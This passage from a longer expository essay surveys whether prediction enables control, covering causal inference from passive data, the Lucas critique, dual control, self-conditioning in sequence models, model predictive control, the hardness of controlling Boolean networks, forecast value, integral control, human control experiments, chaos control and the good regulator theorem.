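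In the doctors' records, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated ones. If a health official gave the drug to everybody, however, only 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody took it 40 per cent would. An insurer forecasting who will survive should use the figures of 74 and 32 per cent, which stay correct for as long as the doctors prescribe as before. The official needs the figures of 25 and 40 per cent. The doctors' prescribing is a feedback rule, and like the 0.5 in the engineer's record, the survival rates mix its effects with those of the drug. (The doctors do better than either blanket policy, with 44 per cent of all patients surviving, because they mostly treat the people whom the drug helps.)

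### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

Pearl (2018) adds a third level, *imagining*, to seeing and doing. It covers what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a theorem about the three levels using *structural causal models*. In these models, each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes and from background factors outside the model. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value.

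Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that, for almost every such model, the facts at one level do not determine all the facts at the next. This holds without exception for the step from seeing to doing, since for every causal model there is another that gives exactly the same probabilities for everything one could observe but different results for at least one intervention. The step from doing to imagining has some exceptions, but a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one.

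One of their small examples shows how two models can fit the same records. Half the patients took a treatment, and half of each group recovered. In the obvious model, the treatment does nothing. The second model has two hidden traits, each of which half the patients have, independently of the other.

- Patients with both traits take the treatment and recover.
- Patients with neither take it and don't recover.
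- Patients with only the first trait don't take it and recover anyway.
- Patients with only the second don't take it and don't recover, but would have done if treated.

The four groups are equally large, so the records look exactly as they would if the treatment were useless. But giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 per cent. The only people who would benefit never get it, so no amount of data about current practice can identify them.

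The limit comes from the kind of data, not the analyst's ability. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that neither more computing nor more data of the same kind would help. This counts against the idea that a good enough passive predictor must eventually work out what its own actions would do. The objection doesn't apply to a predictor whose data include experiments or the results of other people's well-varied actions.

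Passive records still narrow the possibilities. In the drug example, 21.5 per cent of all patients took the drug and survived, and 71 per cent didn't take it. If everyone had taken it, survival would therefore have been between 21.5 and 92.5 per cent. If nobody had taken it, survival would have been between about 23 and 52 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the official still can't tell which policy is better.

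### Causal conclusions without a full experiment

Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem does not make causal inference impossible. People draw causal conclusions from passive data all the time, but they add assumptions, which work by ruling out some of the models that fit the data. The official might assume, for instance, that the doctors decided by blood pressure and otherwise by factors that have nothing to do with survival. Then patients with the same blood pressure differ in treatment only by accident, so the official can compare treated with untreated patients within each blood-pressure group and average the results over the whole population:

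P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z),

where z is blood pressure and the sum runs over its values. About 24 per cent of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who took the drug survived. Among treated patients without it, fewer than 2 per cent survived. The weighted average is 25 per cent, which is the right answer, and the official never had to measure anyone's resistance.

Adjusting for blood pressure works here because of an assumption about how the doctors chose treatments, and the survival records alone cannot confirm it. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives methods that start from a diagram of which variables affect which, and find the effect of an intervention whenever the diagram and the passive data determine it. If the diagram is wrong, the answer can be wrong too.

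A randomised trial needs a weaker assumption. If a coin flip determines who gets the drug, resistance can't affect who takes it, so P(y | x) within the trial equals P(y | do(x)). The coin flip serves the same purpose as the outside signal v(t) in the engineer's feedback loop.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a similar objection to the statistical models that governments used to plan economic policy. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows

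unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose inflation has varied around 2 per cent for years, and everyone expects 2 per cent. A statistician fits a line to the record and finds that unemployment equals 6 − 0.5 × inflation. The line forecasts well, and it seems to imply that a government could cut unemployment to 3 per cent by holding inflation at 6 per cent. But once people expect 6 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 per cent, with inflation still at 6.

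The 6 in the fitted line is the sum of 5 and half of the 2 per cent that people expected, so it changes when their expectations do. Lucas argued that the fitted relations in economic models generally depend on how people form expectations and make plans, which changes when policy does. The economic case is harder than the engineer's because people may change their own rules in response to a new policy, whereas a and b stay the same when the controller's rule changes.

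Many economists responded by building models from things that policy was less likely to change, such as what people want and what firms can produce, and deriving behaviour from those. These models assume a relation that was previously fitted to data, so their policy forecasts can also fail if people do not form expectations the way the model assumes.

Christopher Sims gave a different reply, that real policy changes are mostly ordinary moves within a pattern people already know. If inflation in the example rises to 3 per cent for a year and nobody changes their expectations, the fitted line correctly forecasts unemployment of 4.5 per cent. His reply seems right within limits. Fitted models are safe to use for ordinary moves, but they fail when a policy is new enough to change how people behave, which is often when a government most wants a forecast.

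Another option is to measure how people respond. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018), which cites Lucas as a forerunner, reports a field experiment that did this with 1,557 people in Kenya. Some lenders there use machine learning to set credit limits from customers' phone use, and borrowers learn which habits raise their limits. The researchers built an app that recorded phone use, and paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits. This showed how easily each habit could be faked. Outgoing texts, for example, were easier to fake than incoming calls. The researchers then offered rewards to anyone the app classified as, for example, a high earner. When participants knew the classification rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23 per cent on average. The performance of a model that accounted for how easily each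 habit could be faked fell by only about 8 per cent.

### Disturbing a system in order to control it

A controller built without knowledge of how its inputs affect the system has to learn this while the system is running. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem *dual control*, because each input both moves the system and produces information about how the system responds.

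Controlling a system and learning how it responds can conflict even in a simple example. Let y(t+1) = 1.2 y(t) + b u(t), where b is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. A controller that replaced b with its average, zero, would predict that its inputs have no effect and leave u at 0. It would learn nothing about b while the output grew by a fifth at every step. If it instead set u = −1.2 when y = 1, the next output would be 0 if b = 1 and 2.4 if b = −1. Either result reveals b, and in the second case the controller can bring the output to 0 at the next step. With noise in the system, it would need a larger input, or more than one, to be sure of b.

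In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) notes that engineers can study A, which describes how a system evolves on its own, without touching the system, but can study B, which describes the effect of the input, only by using the input. Rantzer derives a controller for systems where A is known and B, including its sign, is not. The controller adds randomness to its input when the data are insufficient and stops once it has enough. In one simulation of an unstable system, it stays inactive for the first three steps because the state is not yet in a region where learning B would justify the disturbance. It then randomises its input for one step and quickly learns B.

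*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) describes Feldbaum's problem of finding the best dual controller as intractable, so engineers use approximations, such as giving the controller a bonus for trying actions whose effects are uncertain. The paper also notes that running a nearly optimal controller does not produce enough information to identify the system. This is the closed-loop problem again, because someone who has learned to control a system well and then only controls it stops learning what else it might do.

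Machine-learning researchers call this trade-off exploration versus exploitation. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) equates Feldbaum's dual control with Bayesian reinforcement learning. An ordinary adaptive controller uses only what it has already observed, while a dual controller also plans for what it will observe later.

### Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

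Around 2021, researchers began to use *sequence models*, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it, to choose actions. The idea was to train a model on records of an expert at work, use it to predict what the expert would do next, and then take that action. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explained why this can go wrong.

In their smallest example, there are two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on the prize's location, correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it has no information about which box is right, so it picks one at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true probability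 is one half, because it treats its own random choice as if the expert had made it.

The mathematical fix is to condition on observations of the world but treat the model's own actions as interventions, replacing P(o | a) with P(o | do(a)). Computing P(o | do(a)) requires knowing the causal structure. For example, if choosing a box caused the prize to be in it, certainty that the prize was there would be justified.

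Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An expert is therefore six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. If the model pulls arm 3 and treats its own pull as evidence, it multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by six. If it then wins nothing, it divides those odds by three. The odds have doubled overall, although the result should have lowered them.

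In two of three simulated runs of twenty pulls each, the model that treated its pulls as evidence settled on a bad arm. The version that treated them as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three. Three runs are very few, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

The same thing can happen in a conversation, where a language model predicts its next sentences partly from its own earlier ones. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that wrongly says cheeseburgers are on the menu and returns to this claim however often the customer corrects it. They expect the problem to be small when the observations leave little doubt about what the expert knew. To avoid it in training, they propose letting the model act and then showing it what the expert would have done in the resulting situation. This requires access to an expert, and they regarded the problem as unsolved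 when only a fixed set of recordings is available.

Asking such a model for a good outcome leads to a related failure. Suppose people have repeatedly chosen between a certain 5 pounds and a gamble that pays 10 pounds one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Some systems of this period chose actions by imitating what people did in the recorded cases that ended with a high return. All the recorded cases that ended with 10 pounds were winning gambles, so a model asked for 10 pounds will gamble every time and win 1 pound on average. Ortega and colleagues trace such failures to treating the choice of a goal as an observation. Here, conditioning on a return of 10 pounds amounts to assuming that the gamble will win. Later methods label each record with the average return of similar choices, so the gamble is valued at 1 pound and the model no longer favours it.

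Companies no longer rely on prediction alone when they train language models to act as agents. After a model has learned to predict text, they usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and its training depends on the results. This adds data on the effects of actions to the data from observation. According to Schoellig and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a model of the system requires little prior knowledge of how the system works, but a great deal of interaction with the system or a simulator. They add that it does not by itself guarantee that the resulting controller will be stable or safe.

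## Given a model of what each action does, can the right action be found?

Someone can control a system by planning if they have a correct model of what each available action would do, some sequence of actions reaches the target, and there is enough time to compute. They run the possible sequences through the model, pick one that ends at the target, and carry it out. The plan works because the model is correct.

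Sometimes the right sequence can be calculated without trying them one by one. In the greenhouse with its door ajar, a few lines of arithmetic gave the inputs 100 and −90. Without such a shortcut, the sequences have to be searched, and their number grows quickly with the length of the plan. A heater with three settings allows about 3.5 billion sequences over 20 steps. A computer checking a billion a second would get through those in a few seconds, but would take almost 400 years to check every sequence over 40 steps.

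### Plan, act once and look again

Real models are seldom exactly right, and small errors add up over a long plan. A driver following written directions with 20 turns might have a 95 per cent chance of taking each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance of getting all 20 right is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and after one mistake the remaining directions are useless. A driver with a satnav makes the same mistakes but nearly always arrives, because the satnav plans a new route from wherever the car is.

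Engineers call this method *receding-horizon control* or *model predictive control*. At every step the controller does the following:

1. It measures the current state.
2. It uses the model to predict what each candidate sequence of actions would do over the next few steps (the *horizon*).
3. It chooses the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, such as the distance from the target plus the effort used.
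4. It carries out only the first action of that sequence.
5. It observes the result and starts again.

Replanning after each measurement can work even with a poor model. Suppose a system follows y(t+1) = 1.2 y(t) + u(t), but the controller's model has 1.1 in place of 1.2. The output starts at 10 and the target is 0. Under the model, an input of −11 brings the output to 0, and no further input is needed. The actual output after one step is 12 − 11 = 1. If the controller sticks to its plan, the output then grows by 20% at every step and reaches about 32 by step 20. If it measures and replans each time, it next applies −1.1 and the output falls to 0.1, then to 0.01. With replanning, any model value between 0.2 and 2.2 would eventually bring the output to zero.

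Feedback can't undo every mistake. A satnav is little help to a driver who has boarded the wrong ferry. The controller also still relies on forecasts several steps ahead to choose its first action, and those forecasts get worse with distance because each one starts from the last. If every one-step forecast is off by up to ε, and the system multiplies any deviation by a at each step, the error after H steps can reach

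ε (1 + a + a² + … + a^(H−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and 20 steps, this comes to 0.02 for a = 0.5, 0.2 for a = 1 and 1.87 for a = 1.2.

A controller may not need to look very far ahead. In *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) compared receding-horizon control with a controller that knows every future disturbance from the start. They proved that the receding-horizon controller's total penalty exceeds the other's by no more than a fixed amount, however long the task, if the horizon grows with the logarithm of the task's length. Going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles the horizon needed. The proof covers linear systems and assumes perfect forecasts within the horizon.

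When forecasts are imperfect, looking further ahead can do harm. *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (2020) shows that, in systems with one state variable and one input, the controller should use forecasts only up to the point where their error passes a certain threshold. A controller that keeps relying on bad forecasts can still fail even if it replans. In a simulation in *Learning-Augmented Control* (2025), forecasts of the disturbances were perfect for the first third of the run and corrupted later. A standard receding-horizon controller, which replans as it goes, became unstable, while one that adjusted the weight it gave the forecasts during the run stayed stable.

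### Easy to run, hard to invert

Someone with a perfect model of what each action does may still be unable to find the right one. A *cryptographic hash function* is a short program that turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. Suppose a door opens only if the SHA-256 hash of what someone types matches a string printed on the door. Anyone can download the program and use it to predict in a fraction of a second whether a given text will open the door. Some text almost certainly will, but nobody has published a way of finding one that is much better than trying texts one after another, which would take about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, that is about 10⁵⁹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

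Unlike the stranger at the combination lock, who was missing a fact about the lock, the person at this door has all the facts and can predict what every action would do, but still can't get in.

The difficulty depends on how precise the target is. If the door opened for any string beginning with 20 zeros, about one text in a million would work, and a laptop could find one in about a second. Random search works well when a reasonable share of the available actions will do, so finding an action that steers the system may be easy even when finding one that produces an exact outcome is hopeless.

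People designed hash functions to be hard to invert, but the same difficulty can arise in systems that nobody designed that way. Gates and Rocha's on-off models of the yeast cell cycle are examples of *Boolean networks*, in which each node has a rule that sets its next value from the current values of a few others. Running a network forwards is easy, since each step only requires looking up every node's rule once. Controlling it means choosing the settings of a few outside nodes at each step so that the network goes from a given state to a desired one. Akutsu, Hayashida and colleagues proved in *Control of Boolean networks* (2007) that finding such settings is *NP-hard* in general.

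NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. An earlier version of the work, *On the Complexity of Finding Control Strategies for Boolean Networks* (2005), gives a short proof of NP-hardness that starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle that was already known to be NP-hard. The puzzle gives a list of conditions on switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on", and the task is to find settings that satisfy them all.

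Akutsu and colleagues turn the puzzle into a network with one outside node for each switch and one inside node for each condition. An inside node turns on at the next step if its condition holds. All the inside nodes are off at the start, and the target is to have them all on after one step, so the settings that reach the target are exactly the solutions to the puzzle. With 300 switches there are about 10⁹⁰ possible settings. Any one of them can be tested by running the model for a single step, but that doesn't show which one to test.

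Akutsu and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-hard even with only one outside node as input. In their construction, its signal travels along paths of different lengths, so settings made at different times arrive together and act as separate inputs. Accepting a final state that is only nearly right doesn't make the problem easier in general either. They built a network in which a row of nodes copies a single node, so the nodes in the row end up either all right or all wrong.

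The problem becomes easy if the network is a tree, in which no two nodes are linked by more than one path. In the simplest case, all the links lead towards a single root. The branches that meet at a node then share no inputs, so a setting chosen for one branch doesn't affect the others. The controller can therefore work out which values each node can take at each time, starting from the outermost nodes and moving inwards.

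These results depend on an unproved assumption, because nobody knows whether quick methods exist for all the problems in NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described this question, known as P versus NP, as unsolved on 28 November, and it was still open in early December 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), researchers had considered this a "warmup" to proving P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. It doesn't settle P versus NP. If P equals NP, methods that are quick in theory exist both for controlling these networks and for inverting hash functions, although they might be too slow to use in practice.

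NP-hardness also concerns worst cases. If P ≠ NP, no quick method works for every Boolean network, but one may still work for most of the networks people care about. *Polynomial-Time Controllability Analysis of Boolean Networks*, by Kobayashi, Imura and Hiraishi, gives a quick test that covers a wider class of large networks than trees. The test uses only the wiring and checks a sufficient condition for controllability, so a network that fails it may still be controllable. Akutsu and colleagues pointed out that real biological networks often contain stabilising feedback loops, which make them quite unlike the networks in the proof. Experimenters have also found ways to turn one type of cell into another by increasing the activity of a few genes. The hardness results refute the claim that a complete model always lets its owner find the right action, but they don't show that the search is usually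 hopeless.

### The best-looking plan

If the model contains errors, searching harder can make the results worse. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 actions, none of which has any effect. The model estimates each action's effect with a random error drawn from a standard normal distribution, so a typical estimate is off by about one unit. The estimates are right on average, but the planner chooses the action with the highest estimate, which on average looks about 3.2 units better than doing nothing. With a million useless actions, the best would look about 4.9 units better.

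Now suppose that one of the actions works, with a true effect of 2. Among nine useless actions, it has the highest estimate about two times in three, but among 999, only about one time in eight. A wider search gives the planner more chances to find a good action, but far more chances to pick a useless one that scored well by luck. The simplest remedy is to try the actions with the highest estimates and measure their effects again. A useless action that scored 3.2 the first time will score zero on average the second time, because the error in the second measurement doesn't depend on the error in the first.

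How much harm such errors can do depends on the largest of them. If a satnav's estimate for every route is within 5 minutes of the truth, the route it picks is at most 10 minutes slower than the best one. That happens when it underestimates the chosen route by 5 minutes and overestimates the best by 5. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove the general version. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u and D̂(u) its predicted cost. If û is the plan with the lowest predicted cost and u* is the truly best plan, then

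D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2 × (the largest gap between D̂(u) and D(u) among all the plans considered).

This helps when the model is accurate everywhere. But developers usually test a model by its average error on recorded data, and a model with a low average error can still be badly wrong about a plan that nobody in the records tried. If a satnav's map is correct except for one bridge that has collapsed, the satnav will keep sending drivers to the bridge because the route over it looks quick. You et al. use the term *hole* for a plan that the model predicts will work well but that actually works badly. The opposite error, which makes a good plan look bad, matters much less as long as the planner has another good plan to choose.

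An experiment by You and colleagues tested this with *world models*, neural networks that compress camera images into a short list of numbers and predict how those numbers change with each action. A planner generated 300 candidate action sequences at a time and used the model's predictions to search for the best one. On a task of pushing an object into place, three models trained in the same way had similar prediction errors on held-out data, the highest about 16 per cent above the lowest, but their success rates ranged from 78 to 92 per cent. Across all the runs, the rank correlation between prediction error and success was 0.024, almost zero. Accuracy on the states that the planner's own actions could reach was a much better predictor of success, with a correlation of 0.62.

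With only three training runs per method, these correlations are rough, and choosing models by the second measure brought no improvement. The experiment still fits the theory, because a planner uses its model in situations that the training data may not cover. You and colleagues suggest collecting data from those situations or penalizing plans that lead to unfamiliar states. The penalty may also make the planner miss good plans that nobody has tried.

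### When a better forecast gives worse control

World models predict the effects of actions. Many controllers already have a model of those effects and need forecasts only of disturbances, such as wind or traffic. More accurate forecasts of these disturbances don't always give better control.

Zeng, Yin and Yin (2024), in *Does Optimal Control Always Benefit from Better Prediction?*, give a small example. An object starts at 0 on a line, and the controller has two moves of at most one unit each. Between the moves, a disturbance shifts the object by −3 with probability 0.3 or by +2 with probability 0.7. The cost is the square of the object's final distance from 0. The second move is easy to choose, because by then the controller has seen the disturbance and simply pushes against it. The first move depends on the forecast. If the controller believes that the −3 shift has probability q, its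 best first move is 3q − 1, and the expected cost is

1.89 + 9 (q − 0.3)².

The true forecast, q = 0.3, gives the lowest cost. But Zeng and colleagues show that it does not get the best squared-error score, at least when the score is the average squared gap between an outcome drawn from the forecast and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and the true forecast scores 10.5, while a forecast that assigns probability 1 to the +2 shift scores 7.5. Acting on the lower-scoring forecast raises the cost from 1.89 to 2.70.

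The score penalises a forecaster for being honest about uncertainty, so it could reasonably be blamed. Log-likelihood, which rewards a forecast for the probability it gave to what actually happened, doesn't have this flaw, and the true forecast gets the best expected score. But it can still rank two wrong forecasts in the wrong order. A forecast of q = 0.55 gets a better expected score than q = 0.1, but leads to a cost of 2.45 rather than 2.25. This happens because log-likelihood severely penalises a forecast for giving a low probability to something that happens, whereas the cost in this example depends only on how far q is from 0.3.

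The same authors simulated a hybrid car that adjusts the split between its engine and electric motor every second, using a forecast of its speed over the next five seconds. They compared 22 forecasting methods on 112 seconds of recorded driving. Methods with a lower squared error or a better likelihood did not always lead to better control. This shows that the problem can occur with real driving data as well as in invented examples, but the recording is too short to show how often.

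Lin, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, explain more generally why accuracy and usefulness come apart. They study systems such as a drone in gusty wind, where random disturbances push the state around and the controller receives some forecast at each step. They define the *prediction power* of the forecasts as

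(lowest expected cost without the forecasts) − (lowest expected cost with them).

Prediction power has an exact formula for linear systems whose costs are quadratic in the state and the input. For these systems, a receding-horizon controller that minimises expected cost makes the best use of the forecasts, so differences in prediction power come from the forecasts, not from a badly designed controller.

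Lin and colleagues then construct two forecasters of a disturbance with two components. They have the same mean squared error on each component but different prediction power. Suppose two gusts hit a drone and only their sum matters to the controller. Both forecasters are off by 1 on each gust, so their squared errors are the same. One errs in the same direction both times, so it is off by 2 on the sum, while the other errs in opposite directions and gets the sum right. More generally, the value of a forecast depends on how the system responds to its inputs and on what the controller is trying to achieve, and squared error doesn't take either into account.

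How much a controller benefits from a forecast also depends on whether its control rule can use it. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, a program that gradually tuned its own control rule gained nearly all the benefit the forecasts could provide. When the same forecasts arrived one step earlier, the program fell well short of the benefit then available, because its rule used only the latest forecast and the best rule also needed the previous one. Their results assume that the controller's actions affect neither the disturbances nor the forecasts, which is reasonable when the disturbances come from wind but often not when they come from people.

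A forum post, *More accurate models can be worse*, attributes the mismatch to measures of accuracy that weight all information equally, even though a small part of it may be far more useful for choosing an action than all the rest. One response is to judge forecasts by the decisions they lead to. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) considers scoring a forecast of other vehicles' paths by how much the self-driving car's actions differ from what it would have done had it known the true paths. An error that doesn't change the car's actions, such as one about a van turning off two streets away, then doesn't affect the score.

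However, aiming for general accuracy can improve control more than tailoring forecasts to decisions, even though greater accuracy does not guarantee better control. In *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, Preciado (2026) compared two ways of correcting a trained forecaster in a simulated control task. One focused on the errors that affected the value of the chosen plan, while the other, with the same number of adjustable terms, corrected errors without regard to the plan. The first reduced the expected cost by 2.6 per cent and the second by 3.2 per cent, and the second did better in all 200 repetitions.

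## Can a system be controlled by something that cannot predict it?

Receding-horizon control depends on a model of what each action does. Many everyday controllers have no such model and make no forecasts. They measure how far the output is from its target and keep adjusting the input until the difference is gone.

### Correcting errors without forecasting them

Suppose the temperature of a room, y, depends on the setting of a heater, u, through

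y(t) = g u(t) + d,

where g is the strength of the heater's effect and d is the temperature the room would have without it. The controller knows neither g nor d. It has a target r and follows the rule

u(t+1) = u(t) + k (r − y(t)).

Engineers call this *integral control*, because the input is a running total of past errors, multiplied by k. Writing e(t) = r − y(t) for the error gives

e(t+1) = r − g u(t+1) − d = r − g u(t) − d − gk e(t) = (1 − gk) e(t).

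Each step multiplies the error by 1 − gk, so the error shrinks whenever gk lies between 0 and 2, whatever the value of d. With g = 1, k = 0.5, d = 7, r = 20 and the heater starting at 0, the errors are 13, 6.5, 3.25 and so on. The input approaches 13, the setting that someone who knew g and d would have calculated. If the weather then turns colder and d drops to 3, the error jumps to 4 and starts halving again, although the controller had no forecast of the change.

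The controller still needs a measurement of the output, the sign of g, and a bound on the size of g. If the heater cooled the room, with g = −1, the errors would grow from 13 to 19.5 and then 29.25. With k = 0.5, the rule works for any g between 0 and 4, but at g = 5 the room swings further above and below the target each time. An engineer who is unsure about g can choose a smaller k and accept slower correction. Knowing the sign and a bound amounts to a crude action-conditional prediction that more heating will warm the room by no more than a certain amount. The designer needs to know this even though the controller never calculates a forecast.

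Delay tightens the limits. If the input takes one extra step to act, like the tap of a shower with a long pipe, gk must stay below 1. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) gives the equivalent limit for a controller that acts continuously. With a delay of λ, its gain (the counterpart of k) must stay below about 1/λ. A controller with a model of the pipe could allow for the water already on its way, so it could safely react faster.

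Kennaway also simulated an integral controller facing a smoothly varying random disturbance that the controller never measured. The remaining errors were about 23 times smaller than the disturbance. The controller's action was almost exactly opposite to the disturbance, with a correlation of −0.999. An observer could infer the disturbance's present value from the action, but not its future values.

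### The sugar factory

People can also control systems they cannot explain, though the best-known evidence for this is weaker than it first seemed. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people run simulated systems. In one of them, a sugar factory, the participant chooses the number of workers at each step and the output follows

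P(t) = 2 W(t) − P(t−1),

where P is the output in thousands of tons and W the workforce in hundreds. Both stay between 1 and 12, and on two-thirds of the trials a random component moves the output up or down by one. Participants do not know the equation. Their target is 9,000 tons, and anything from 8,000 to 10,000 counts as a hit.

Practice improved people's control of such systems but not their answers to written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only if they also talked through what they were doing as they worked. People who controlled the systems better also tended to give worse answers. Some psychologists took this as evidence of two separate ways of learning, one conscious and one unconscious, that inhibit each other.

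Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation. The questions asked what output would follow from a given output and workforce. Someone who quickly brings the factory to its target and keeps it there sees few other situations, while someone who keeps missing sees many. In their experiment with 38 students, those who hit the target more often in the second block of trials had met fewer different situations (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had met more situations answered more questions correctly (0.37).

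The explanation has limits. In a second experiment, some participants had a new target in every block. They saw more situations than the others but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24, compared with 9.7), perhaps because they had too much to remember. Buchner and colleagues meant their argument to explain only the negative correlations, and accepted that there was other evidence of a gap between control and verbal knowledge.

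Their data also give a more basic reason to doubt that the participants controlled the factory at all. On average the students hit the target on 7.6 of the first 30 trials and 9.1 of the next 30, somewhat less often than in the original study. In a simulation, employing 900 workers on every trial, regardless of what the factory did, scored 10.3. Someone who knew the equation could score about 25. The students also had some ability to predict the factory, since they answered about 5 of 12 questions correctly and guessing would have given 3 at most. The typical student was poor at both prediction and control, so the sugar factory is a much weaker example of control without prediction than the heater.

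### Small pushes to a chaotic system

Chaotic systems are hard to forecast far ahead, but some are easy to control. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how in 1990. A chaotic system keeps passing close to states or cycles that it would stay in for ever if it reached them exactly, but they are unstable, so it soon drifts away. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to one, and then adjust a parameter slightly at each step to keep it there.

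The simplest example is the equation

x(t+1) = a x(t) (1 − x(t)), with a = 3.8.

Here x jumps irregularly between 0 and 1. It would stay constant at x* = 0.737, but near that point each step multiplies the difference between x and x* by about −1.8. Raising a by a small amount h raises the next x by 0.194h, so choosing h = 9.28 (x − x*) returns the next x to about x*. If the controller can change a by at most 0.1, this works only within about 0.011 of x*, so the controller waits until x comes that close. If x reaches 0.747, for example, its next value would be 0.718 without control, but raising a to 3.894 makes it 0.736. The changes in a needed after that are much smaller.

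An error of a millionth in the starting value of x typically grows to a tenth in under 30 steps, so nobody can forecast the uncontrolled system for long. The controller needs to predict only one step ahead, and only when x is near x*. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that one can estimate the necessary numbers from a record of the system's behaviour, without knowing its equations. Once the pushes begin, x is easy to forecast because it stays at 0.737. However, the choice of targets is limited, since holding x at 0.5, for example, would require lowering a to 2, far more than a small push.

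This supports von Neumann's idea that instability lets small pushes control a system, at least for simple systems. The atmosphere is harder to control, partly because it has so many variables that it will not return close to a chosen state within any useful time. Researchers who simulate weather control therefore rely on frequent forecasts. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun simulated control using the Lorenz model, three equations for a simplified flow of heated air. According to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, they made forecasts from several slightly different starting states and used the difference between the best and worst forecasts to design the next push.

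*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) combines repeated forecasts with receding-horizon control. This method kept the Lorenz model in one wing with smaller pushes than Miyoshi and Sun's method needed for the same planning horizon. Planning further ahead reduced the pushes more, because their effects had longer to grow. Later work applied the 2024 method to a simulated tropical cyclone, apparently the first use of such techniques in a realistic simulation of the atmosphere. Attempts to control real storms have been cruder. For example, aircraft in Project Stormfury seeded hurricanes with silver iodide to try to weaken them.

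### The good regulator theorem

The heater and the chaotic system suggest that control needs very little prediction. Conant and Ashby made the most famous opposing argument in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They concluded from their theorem that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system must build a model of it, and that the brain must therefore work by forming models of its surroundings.

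In their set-up, S is what happens in the system, R is the regulator's response, and the two together fix an outcome Z. For the room, S might be the weather, R the heater's setting and Z the temperature indoors. Each event in S has a fixed probability, and the regulator has a probability of making each response to each event. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

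H(Z) = − Σ p(z) log p(z),

as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

According to the theorem, the simplest of the most successful regulators always makes the same response to the same event, so that R = h(S) for some function h. To see why, suppose that a regulator's setting on cold days sometimes leads to 18 degrees and sometimes to 20. If 20 is the more common outcome overall, producing it more often on cold days makes the outcomes less spread out. For instance, changing the overall split from 60–40 to 70–30 lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. A regulator that already has the lowest possible entropy can't be improved this way, so all its responses to cold days must lead to the same temperature. It can then use just one of them without changing the outcome.

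Conant and Ashby call h a model because the regulator's actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping h". This is a very weak sense of "model". A thermostat's on-off rule counts, and *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rule that responds the same way to everything could count too. The forum post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a heater that kept the room at exactly 50 degrees would score as well as one that kept it at 20. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, but called them unnecessarily complex.

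People still cite the theorem in its strong form. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, accepts that regulation requires an internal model and says that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature. A thermostat does so only if a fixed rule for responding to temperature counts as a model.

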